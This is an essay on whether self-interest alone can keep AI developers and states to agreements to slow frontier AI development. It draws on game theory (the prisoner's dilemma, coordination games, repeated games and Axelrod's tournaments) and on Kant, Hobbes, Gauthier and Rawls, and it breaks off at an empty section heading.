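# Can self-interest alone sustain binding cooperation among AI developers and states?

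## The question and the ideas it needs

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and they compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. Their governments compete for economic and military advantage. Many of the people in this race now think it is dangerous. AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces the next AI systems, and progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies gave this warning in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and added that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

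If all the parties agreed to slow down together, none would need to lose ground, but something would have to keep them to the agreement. The United States and China have no authority above them to enforce it. The US government could order all American companies to slow down, but it would then face China in much the same position as each company had faced its rivals. So it matters whether self-interest alone could sustain an agreement. The question is hardest if we assume the parties have no goodwill at all. Could they still bind themselves if each cared only about how things turned out for itself, shared no ideals with the others, and would break its word as soon as it gained by doing so?

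### What "binding" can mean

That depends on what "bind" means. Lawyers use it to mean that an agreement creates a legal obligation. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, states that "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it", and Article 27 bars a state from excusing a breach by citing its domestic law. The obligation exists even if no one can enforce it, so a government that breaks a treaty has broken the law but may face no consequences.

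In everyday commerce, people expect an outside enforcer to make promises binding. A builder who takes a deposit and disappears can expect a court order, backed by the police. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has separate branches for situations with and without such an enforcer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that "cooperative" theory starts from the binding agreements players could make, while "non-cooperative" theory starts only from what each player can do and wants. Non-cooperative theory applies to great powers because they have no outside enforcer.

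An agreement can survive there too. In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, the economist Telser (1987) described a deal that lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing than stopping. No judge decides whether a violation has occurred. The injured party's only recourse is to end the deal, so each party weighs the gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and walked away. Telser opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so is against his interest. The theory of self-enforcing agreements is in effect an account of which promises rulers would still keep if they all followed that advice.

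Self-interest can directly produce this self-enforcing kind of agreement, but its connection to the other two senses is looser. It can lead a state to sign a treaty, which creates a legal obligation, but that obligation gives an egoist no new reason to comply unless a breach would bring some harm, such as retaliation or a damaged reputation. Interested parties might also agree to set up an enforcer. The enforcer would have to be strong enough to coerce them and have some reason of its own to do so fairly, so the same problem would arise again for the enforcer. More enforcement is also not always better. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to studies of private contracts in which coercive sanctions seem to crowd out the parties' own willingness to comply, and explore whether this could also happen between states.

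### Interest, values and beliefs

Self-interest here means a party's concern only for its own outcomes, including what it would suffer in a disaster that also hits others. A government that restrains its AI companies because it fears losing control of its own country is acting from self-interest, even if the whole world benefits.

If satisfying any desire counts as self-interest, the claim that everyone acts from self-interest becomes true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. In one sense he did what he most wanted to do, so this definition makes him as selfish as a soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade. Self-interest could then sustain any agreement, but we would learn nothing from saying so.

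Enlightened self-interest counts long-run and indirect effects, above all how others will respond. An old argument for it is that someone who breaks promises whenever it is convenient soon finds that nobody accepts them, so an egoist does better to keep even the inconvenient ones and benefit from trust later. The encyclopedia's entry gives two limits to this argument. First, it provides no reason to deal fairly with those who can neither cooperate usefully nor retaliate. Second, it depends on later gains that outweigh the present sacrifice, and some sacrifices are too large for that. Losing one's life is the clearest case, though passing up an enormous prize can be another. The second limit is especially important for AI because a developer that expects the first decisive system to put its owner beyond the reach of rivals has little use for being trusted afterwards. Even far-sighted self-interest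 may then favor breaking the deal.

Shared values are ends that the parties hold in common for their own sake. For example, each might value the survival of humanity even where its own survival is not at stake. Parties can agree about the facts without sharing values. Two smugglers who despise each other will both bail if they can see that their boat is sinking, because each wants to save himself. Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane drew a similar distinction in 1993 between normative and causal ideas, according to Baripedia's *The study of ideas and ideologies in political science*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He was making a claim about facts and advantage, which a complete egoist could accept. The hard version of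 the question therefore allows shared beliefs about risk. These beliefs matter a great deal, because what a party believes about the danger determines what it thinks it would gain by racing.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios called the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The name comes from a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row in 1950. In the version used here, two AI developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters for the argument.

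| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1. Each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Checking each cell shows which choices qualify. If both developers show restraint, each gets 3 but could get 5 by switching to racing. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 but could get 1 by racing too. If both race, each gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to restraint alone, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

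Promises do not change this, because making a promise does not alter the payoffs. Taking turns does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. He therefore offers none, and both lose their crops. Decent people might help each other anyway, but then those figures were wrong, because payoffs have to include everything a party cares about. For an AI developer, that means its fear of catastrophe as well as its revenue.

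### The coordination game

Once that fear is in the table, the game may be a different one. The Royal Swedish Academy gives an example in which two generals choose between war and peace. With the choices renamed, its payoffs are these:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers restraint if B restrains, 4 against 3, but still prefers to race if B races, 2 against 0. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The mixed outcomes are not, because either side would gain by switching. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, with fixed odds.) This is a coordination game, which philosophers often call a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

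Both sides prefer the equilibrium in which both show restraint, but they may not reach it. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer who thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will restrain therefore does better by racing, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared this situation to a householder meeting a burglar at night when both have guns. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other will shoot first.

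Having more parties makes the problem worse. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes Amartya Sen's 1967 distinction between the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the "assurance problem", in which restraint is the best choice only if everyone else restrains themselves. Suppose six AI developers face an assurance problem with the payoffs above, and one racer is enough to spoil the deal. If each developer thinks every other one is 90% likely to hold back, and that they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is about 59%. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so all six race.

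Axios's description, that everyone is safer if all slow down together and whoever slows alone loses, fits both tables. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma it would race, to get 5 instead of 3, while in the coordination game it would stop too. Which game applies depends mostly on what developers believe. A company confident that it can control whatever it builds sees a large prize in racing alone, while one that expects a lone racer to lose control just as surely as several racers would sees very little. Two such companies could easily be rivals, and then the confident one is enough to wreck the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma works through this asymmetric case and shows that if one player will race regardless and the other knows it, the other races too.

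The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other side is restraining itself doesn't help, because that is when racing brings the highest payoff. Somebody has to change the incentives. A 3-point penalty on anyone who races while the other restrains would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Repeated dealings can have the same effect if each side expects a breach now to bring losses later. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium after the penalty, so the parties also need assurance, meaning good evidence that the others will hold back. In a coordination game, assurance is all they need. One side can provide it by going first, because if A stops visibly and for good, B does better to stop as well.

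Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 economics prize with Schelling, doubted that the parties could assure each other just by talking in games like the one above, where each side wants the other to show restraint whether or not it plans to do so itself. A declaration of restraint then conveys no information, since a player who meant to race would make it too. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested this on 160 people in Manchester with two coordination games that had almost the same payoffs. In the first, the cautious choice gave the same payoff whatever the opponent did, so a cautious player had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. In the second, as in the games Aumann had in mind, even a cautious player gained if the opponent cooperated. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome in either game. When both players could first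 announce their intentions, they reached it 70% of the time in the first game and 18.5% of the time in the second. In the second game, players made the cooperative choice less than half the time even when both had just announced it.

Talk worked much better in the experiment behind *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, where only one player sent a message. After a cooperative message, 94% of moves were cooperative, compared with 35% when there were no messages. This effect appeared when the sender chose the message before choosing a move, but it largely disappeared when the receiver knew that the sender had already moved. AI developers are clearly in Aumann's kind of game, because each gains if its rivals slow down, whatever its own plans are. A company that calls for restraint while training its next, larger system looks much like a sender who has already moved. Words may help at the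 margin, but a party that needs to be two-thirds sure its rivals will cooperate will want to see evidence too.

### Five questions for any agreement

To judge whether self-interest held a real agreement together, one can start from Telser's comparison of the gain from a violation with the loss that follows. This requires knowing what each party gained by restraint, since a party that gained nothing had no reason to join unless somebody paid it. It also requires knowing what each party would have gained by breaching the agreement, especially while the others held back. That gain determines which of the two games the party was playing. It also shows whether the party stood to gain from free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself.

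Cooperation also depends on whether the other parties would detect a breach in time to respond. The response window is the time a party has to answer a secret breach before the violator benefits from it. Verification, the means by which parties check on each other, must be fast enough to reveal the breach within that window. The Royal Swedish Academy lists delayed observation among the conditions that make cooperation harder to sustain, along with large numbers of players, infrequent dealings and a short horizon. Timely detection may be slightly easier with firms and governments than with individuals, since firms and governments often have to deliberate in public before they act.

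A threat to punish a breach deters only if the party making it would want to carry it out when the moment came. Having the power to punish is therefore not enough, because punishment usually leaves the punisher worse off too. In Telser's kind of agreement, the only punishment is to end the deal. If two countries had paused AI development because they feared a race, ending the deal would mean restarting that race.

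The last question, often the hardest to answer, is what besides self-interest sustained the agreement. The encyclopedia's entry on egoism observes that a person who acts for long enough as if others mattered will look like someone who believes they do. The same is true of states and companies. Nobody can tell from a kept promise alone whether the parties kept it out of calculation, out of conscience, or because both knew they could not ignore a court.

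## Kant's nation of devils and the problem of who enforces the law

One way to separate calculation from conscience is to imagine people who have no conscience, as Immanuel Kant did in his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*. He argued that the problem of establishing a state is "soluble even for a nation of devils (if only they have understanding)", as quoted in Paul Guyer's *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025). Kant was answering what he described as a common claim, that only a nation of angels could live as a republic because selfish people were not capable of so fine a constitution. By a republic he meant a state with representative government, in which the people who carry out the laws do not also make them.

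### The devils' constitution

Kant's devils are selfish but able to reason. Each wants to survive and sees that it would be safer under laws that apply to everyone, but is secretly inclined to exempt itself. A devil with a full barn wants a law against theft but would also like to rob the barn next door. It wants the law to restrain others and the exemption only for itself, so every other devil will oppose that exemption. Kant concludes that a constitution can set these private intentions against one another so that the devils behave in public as if they did not have them.

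Nobody in Kant's nation of devils becomes a better person, and he counted that as an advantage. He thought that making people good might be impossible, whereas organising their selfishness requires only knowing how it works. He also reversed the usual order of causes by arguing that a good constitution gives a people good morals.

Kant's devils cooperate mainly because they are coerced. They have to put themselves under laws that someone will enforce, so that a penalty removes the gain from cheating, much as it does in a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty may have to be large. Suppose a theft is worth 10 to a devil and the police catch one thief in five. The penalty must then exceed 50 to deter the devil, because its average loss per theft is only a fifth of the penalty. A devil would make this calculation for every law and break any law where the expected penalty was smaller than the gain.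 Human societies can manage with less reliable policing because many people don't steal even when they could.

It is also unclear how the devils would form a state in the first place. In an appendix to the essay, Kant points out that every member of a group may want to live under law without the group wanting it collectively, and that no single member can turn these separate wishes into a common will. He expected force to unite them. He also doubted that a lawgiver who had just made a nation out of "a horde of savages" would then let the nation make its own laws. So the state begins with someone strong enough to impose it, and a devil in that position has no obvious reason to accept limits on itself.

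### The master who needs a master

A thief who faces a penalty of 50 would pay a policeman 40 to ignore the theft. If the policeman is a devil too, somebody has to watch him, and that person is also a devil. Making the penalty harsher only raises the bribe the policeman can ask for.

Kant had described this regress in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* in 1784, eleven years before he wrote about devils. He wrote that man is an animal that needs a master, because each person wants a law that limits everyone and is tempted to exempt himself from it. But the master must also be human, so he needs a master too. Electing a group of rulers doesn't help, since each of them will abuse his freedom if no one above him can use force. The highest master, Kant wrote, "should be just in himself, and yet a man." He called a complete solution impossible, and said that even an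 approximation would need a correct idea of the constitution, long experience and, above all, a good will.

Devils lack good will, so the two texts seem to conflict. In *The crooked timber of mankind* (2009), Guyer addresses part of the puzzle by asking why people's being made of crooked timber should make the problem of justice insoluble, when societies have courts and penalties precisely because people are like this. His answer is that the people who run the courts and impose the penalties are made of the same timber. In his later essay, Guyer argues that devils, like good pupils of Thomas Hobbes, could work out what the laws of a just state should be, but nobody could rely on them to create that state or keep it going. Each devil would support the state only while it thought that doing so served its own interest, and nobody could count on all of them thinking so all the time. Guyer argues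 that dividing power among lawmakers, executives and judges does not remove the difficulty, because no one is left to force these officials to do their jobs justly, so at least the rulers must be moral.

Ileana Beade disagrees. In *La constitución republicana y el pueblo de demonios* (2017) she accepts that Kant did not change his mind between the two texts, but argues that he was answering two different questions. In 1784 he asked whether a perfectly just republic could ever exist, and said no. In 1795 he asked what it takes to set up a legitimate state, and said that it does not take virtue. Rulers have selfish inclinations like everyone else. Beade argues that if a republic had to wait for them to become moral, we would have to give up on republics altogether, whereas Kant urged people to approach the ideal gradually.

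Beade's distinction removes the contradiction and suits the modest claim about devils, which concerns only their public conduct, but I find it less helpful on the regress. As she says, rational devils will see that they need coercive laws. This gives them a reason to want the laws enforced against others, without giving the enforcer a reason to enforce them against itself. Even a mediocre state needs its officials to restrain themselves most of the time.

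Enforcing the law may not require anyone at the top. Kant speaks of arranging powers in pairs so that each cancels the harm the other would do, and officials could form a circle in which each has someone to fear. For example, legislators would cut the budget of a minister who defies the courts because they expect to be his next victims. This is a coordination game, in which an official gains by resisting an abuse if he expects the others to resist too, but does better to take a share of the spoils if he expects them to join in the abuse. Self-interest could therefore lead devils to uphold a tyranny just as well as a constitution.

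Subjects can threaten a ruler as well. Kant denied them any right to rebel, and Guyer's case for moral rulers relies partly on that denial, but devils would ignore the prohibition. A ruler who fears revolt has a selfish reason to govern tolerably, though how well this works depends on how accurately rulers judge the danger. Guyer mentions Louis XVI, who wrongly thought small concessions would save his crown, and Charles I, who wrongly thought standing firm would save his. Both were executed, so the threat was real, but it had not made either of them govern differently in time.

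### From citizens to states

In 1784 Kant argued that states, like individuals, should leave their lawless condition. He wanted them to join a league in which even the smallest state could expect security from "a united power" acting under common laws. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre had earlier proposed something similar for the Christian rulers of Europe, with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and an international army. Pauline Kleingeld notes in *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006) that at this stage Kant, like Saint-Pierre, appealed to rulers' enlightened self-interest to show that the plan was feasible.

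By 1795 Kant had dropped the army from his plan. The second main article of *Perpetual Peace*, in Mary Campbell Smith's translation, calls for a federation of free states, a "covenant of peace" meant to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. Its members keep their freedom and do not submit to common laws or to coercion. Kant argued that states already have a legal order inside their borders, so others have no right to force them into a wider one, though they might force a lawless individual into one. He also feared a single superpower, because he thought laws weaken as a government's territory grows and expected a world monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. His third reason was that states did not want a common master.

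Scholars dispute how far this was a retreat. Kant wrote that reason requires a world republic, and that a voluntary league is only its "negative surrogate". Most readers have taken his acceptance of the league as a concession to realism that fits poorly with the rest of his philosophy. Kleingeld argues that he kept the world republic as the final goal and saw the league as the only legitimate way to reach it, because forcing a state to join would override its people's right to govern themselves. On either reading, the league cannot compel its members, and Kant admitted that hostility would remain "with a constant threat of its breaking out".

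The argument about devils therefore does not extend to states. It relied on coercive law to cancel each devil's wish to exempt itself, but Kant proposed no such coercion for states, which have the same wish. He looked for a substitute mainly in self-interest. War was becoming ruinously expensive. In a republic, the citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war must consent to it, whereas a king can declare one as if it were "a kind of pleasure party" and go on enjoying his banquets. Kant also thought that the spirit of commerce, which cannot coexist with war, sooner or later takes hold of every nation.

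None of these is dependable. Kleingeld reports that over two centuries democracies did not fight one another, but were at least as inclined to fight non-democracies as non-democracies were to fight each other. She points out that if citizens oppose war only because of the burdens it places on them, the citizens of a very powerful state may decide that defeating a weak one is worth those burdens. Their representatives may also come from a different class from the people who die in the war.

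Kant links commerce to both peace and war. In his supplement, he writes that the power of money is perhaps the most reliable force a state can use, and that it pushes states towards peace. But in his preliminary articles, the conditions that states must meet before a lasting peace is possible, he writes that money might well be the most reliable instrument of war if it were not so hard to find out how much of it a state has. He also calls public credit, the invention of "a commercial people", a dangerous power because it makes war easy to begin. Trade gives a state both something to lose by fighting and the means to fight, and which effect is stronger will vary from case to case.

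The same articles briefly describe an arms race. Standing armies, Kant says, provoke states to outdo one another in numbers of soldiers, with no limit. The expense eventually makes peace more oppressive than a short war, and states attack to escape the burden. Here each state's concern for its own safety and budget leads to war. Kant wanted standing armies eventually abolished, but he offered no way to ensure that all states disbanded them together.

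Perhaps this is why Kant called nature the guarantor of peace and then heavily qualified the guarantee. He says the selfish forces he describes are not reliable enough for anyone to predict peace. They show only that peace is not a fantasy, which he thinks is enough to make working for it a duty. This guarantee therefore offers very little to someone who recognises no duties.

### Treaties with secret reservations

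Kant's first preliminary article declares a peace treaty invalid if a party signs it while secretly reserving grounds for a future war. Such a treaty is only a truce between sides too exhausted to go on fighting. Kant had a recent example. Kleingeld mentions that the peace France and Prussia made at Basel in 1795 contained secret reservations of this sort. The sixth article forbids assassination, poisoning and other tactics that would destroy all trust between enemies, because they could never make peace without some confidence in each other. Kant put both articles among the rules that states must obey at once, whatever their circumstances.

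Kant's first article forbids states to sign a treaty while secretly meaning to escape it. His devils could not honestly sign under that rule, because he defined them as beings who want a law but secretly mean to escape it. Inside a state, this secret intention does little harm because the police can respond when a devil acts on it. Between states there are no police, so Kant had to ask governments to be sincere, which nobody can verify.

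Kant knew how governments behaved. In the first appendix he lists the maxims of worldly politicians: seize the advantage and justify it afterwards, deny responsibility for whatever goes wrong, and set your rivals against each other. He says great powers are ashamed of failing when they use these maxims, but not of the maxims themselves. He contrasts such politicians with the "moral politician", who pursues advantage within the limits of what is right. The opposite of the moral politician is the "political moralist", who adapts morality to suit a statesman's purposes. In Kant's view, international law as the political moralist makes it is mere words, because the parties sign its contracts while secretly intending to break them.

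Kant also argued that duty is easier to discern than advantage, because a ruler who pursues only advantage must foresee the consequences of each choice, and nobody knows enough to do that. This is a fair point against overconfident schemers, but a cautious egoist can allow for his own ignorance and still break a treaty when the gain is large and immediate.

Kant did not think that real people were devils. He remarks in a footnote that everyone believes he would respect the law and follow it faithfully if he could be sure that others would do the same, and that a government partly provides this assurance. Such people are playing a coordination game, and good information about one another might be enough to make them cooperate, whereas devils would also need the threat of a penalty. When Kant relies on a league without coercive power to preserve peace, he is assuming that states resemble his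 human beings more than his devils, or will come to. On his account, self-interest alone leads states to negotiate and often makes war unattractive, but it does not make them keep agreements they would gain by breaking.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes had already asked whether someone who cares only for himself has a reason to keep his word at such a moment. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), a character he calls the Foole takes the sceptical side and holds that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that because everyone has to look after himself, it is reasonable for a person to decide whether to make or keep an agreement by what benefits him.

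Hobbes limits his reply to the Foole to covenants where the other party has already performed or where some power can compel performance. In his view, mutual promises without security on either side are not covenants. He argues that breaking a covenant is a mistake even on the Foole's own terms. A breach may turn out well by luck, but we should judge a decision by what the person could foresee, and he should foresee ruin. Nobody can survive in a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him, so a group that lives by mutual defence would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on others making that mistake.

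This is a good argument from reputation, which game theorists later made precise, but it gives nobody a reason to perform first. Hobbes says in the previous chapter that whoever does so without a common power to compel the other side has no assurance of getting anything back. The argument also depends on discovery, because a secret breach does not damage anyone's reputation. Suppose that a cheater gains 10 but would lose 1,000 if excluded from the group. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 1%. Hobbes thinks that no sensible person would rely on such odds, and he is often right, but the Foole may judge the odds differently.

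The reply also assumes that the cheat will go on needing allies. Hobbes thought men roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. States are much less equal, and if breaking an agreement made one of them strong enough to do without allies, losing them would no longer be a penalty. Hobbes does consider the man who seizes a throne by rebellion, and answers that the rebel could not reasonably expect to succeed and that his success would teach others to overthrow him in the same way. Both answers are weaker against a rebel who has good prospects and the power to stop anyone from copying him.

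### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever benefits him most at each moment, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements with those he expects to keep theirs, provided that this leaves him better off than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier assumes that people can partly see one another's dispositions, so constrained maximisers find each other fairly often and straightforward maximisers fool them only sometimes.

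Whether constraint pays then depends on how often each of these happens. Take the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for cooperating, 1 each if both cheat and 0 for the victim. Let *r* be the share of constrained people in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. Everyone gets 1 when nothing special happens. A constrained person gains 2 more when he meets and recognises another, and loses 1 when someone fools him, so he can expect 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 4 whenever he fools someone, and can expect 1 + 4*rq*. Constraint is the better disposition if

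*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/2*r*.

If half the population is constrained, recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as deception. If only a tenth is, it must be more than 6.5 times as likely. Trustworthy people therefore do well only where they are numerous and easy to tell apart from cheats.

The main objection is that this shows only that it pays to *have* the disposition. Once the other side has performed its part, cheating still pays more than keeping the agreement. Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man whose family is at the mercy of an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational, the actions that express it are rational too.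 Many philosophers have not accepted this, and a devil certainly wouldn't. It would try to look constrained until the other side had performed, and then reconsider whether to keep the agreement.

The difficulty is worse for states. Gauthier's argument needs a disposition that lasts and that others can see, but a government may lose office before it is tempted to break the agreement. Its successor did not acquire the disposition and may have won power by promising to abandon the agreement.

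### Rawls and the balance of interests

John Rawls was more concerned with describing an agreement among people like the Foole, which he called a modus vivendi, than with refuting the Foole. His example in *Political Liberalism* (1993) is a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators write the terms so that neither state would gain by violating them and both know this. Each state then complies out of national interest, including its interest in being known for honouring treaties. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. Rawls does not deny that it can work, but each state remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense and may do so if circumstances change.

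His historical example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either would have dropped toleration once it became dominant. This suggests testing any agreement by asking whether the parties would still keep it if the balance of power moved sharply in favour of one of them. If they would not, the agreement will last only as long as the balance does, however sincerely everyone supports it today.

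Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become more stable as people who had tolerated one another out of necessity came to think toleration right in itself. Kleingeld describes a similar hope in Kant, who expected a peace that began in self-interest to free money for education and improve the states that enjoyed it, until their people came to see as right what they had first accepted as prudent. Such a change takes generations, and the balance of interests has to hold in the meantime.

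## Repeated games between egoists in tournaments and laboratories

Rawls's negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by violating. No such terms exist in a single prisoner's dilemma. But if the same two parties meet repeatedly, each can respond later to the other's breach, and even a party with no conscience may keep its word to protect the gains it expects from future meetings. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) calls this prospect "the shadow of the future" and considers it a basis for cooperation "even among egoists".

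### When keeping an agreement pays

Let *T* be what a party gets in a round when it races and the other side restrains itself, *C* what each gets from mutual restraint, and *R* what each gets from mutual racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma these were 5, 3 and 1. Suppose both parties follow what game theorists call the grim trigger, where each restrains itself until the other races once, then races forever. Let *w* be the weight a party puts on the next round, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 in the next round is then worth 3*w* now, and the same payoff one round later is worth 3*w*².

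A party that keeps the agreement gets *C* + *wC* + *w*²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − *w*). A party that breaks it gets *T* once and *R* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + *wR*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*C*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wR*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, so an egoist who cares half as much about the next round as about this one has just enough reason to keep the agreement. If the prize for racing alone rises to 20, the weight must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The required weight approaches 1 as the prize grows.

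A round in this formula is the time that passes before the other side can respond. If a breach stays secret for *k* rounds, the violator collects *T* in each of those rounds, and *w* to the power of *k* has to reach the same threshold. If a party's weight is 0.9 per year and the prize is 5, the agreement survives even if a breach takes six years to discover, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. When the prize is 20, the other side must respond within a year, because after two years the weight has fallen to 0.81. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) builds the same delay into a model of treaties and finds that faster detection makes more agreements enforceable.

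### Games that may end

The weight also falls if the dealings might end. A government might value next year's payoff at 95% of this year's but see a 10% chance that the agreement will have lapsed by then, perhaps because of an election or a new technology. Its weight is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is more than enough to sustain cooperation when the prize is 5 but too little when it is 20.

Cooperation between egoists can fail from the start if both sides know which round is last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, neither side has future cooperation to protect in the tenth, so both race. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, when restraint can no longer earn restraint in return, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Fearon gives this argument little weight because small changes to the game upset it, such as making the players unsure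 when the last round will come. That seems right for states, which seldom know when their dealings will end.

A breach that ends the game is a more serious problem. Fearon gives the example of civil wars, in which a faction that seizes the state can destroy its opponents or weaken them for good, so they can no longer punish it. A developer that expects to build a decisive AI system may see its prospects the same way. Suppose a breach has a chance *s* of putting the violator beyond retaliation, after which it gets *T* in every round. The required weight then becomes (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*) divided by 1 − *s*. With a prize of 5, no amount of patience will sustain the agreement once *s* reaches 50%. With a prize of 20, the limit is just under 11%.

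### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, holds that if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more on average than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by racing. Permanent mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium, since it gives each player 3. So can an arrangement in which A races every third round while B always shows restraint. A then averages 3.67 and B averages 2, which B accepts because the alternative is mutual racing and a payoff of 1. Permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

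The theorem therefore shows that egoists could cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved an important version of it, called the theory "somewhat disappointing" for this reason, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016). Researchers have to observe players to learn which equilibrium they reach.

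### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between computer programs, most of them written by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won. Axelrod published the result and invited entries for a second tournament. Tit for tat won that one too, in a field of 63 programs.

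The tournaments offered very good conditions for cooperation. Both used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which a weight of 0.5 on the next move is enough to sustain cooperation. In the second tournament, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so the weight was above 0.996. Entrants in that tournament also knew how well tit for tat had done and often designed their programs to cooperate with it.

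Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. Another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit for tat but has ways of breaking out of cycles of retaliation. When the researchers added 209 other strategies, the best of the original entries came sixteenth. Programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another and seem to have exploited weaker opponents.

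Tit for tat also did worse when players made mistakes. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. For example, suppose A and B both play tit for tat and A breaches by accident. B retaliates in the next round, just as A goes back to cooperating. A then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves them both racing. In the long run such a pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table, and each player averages 2.25 instead of 3. The grim trigger does even worse. If each side errs 1% of the time, an error is more likely than not to have destroyed the agreement by the thirty-fifth round.

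Real agreements have errors too, as when an analyst misreads a photograph or a subordinate ignores an order. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared several remedies. A generous player lets some breaches go unpunished, which works very well against players that have not adapted to errors. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own accidental breach without retaliating, which helps two players who know about errors quickly resume cooperating. Better verification reduces the need for generosity, which is risky between egoists because a rival that learns how many breaches you overlook has a reason to commit that many.

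### What people do when they play for money

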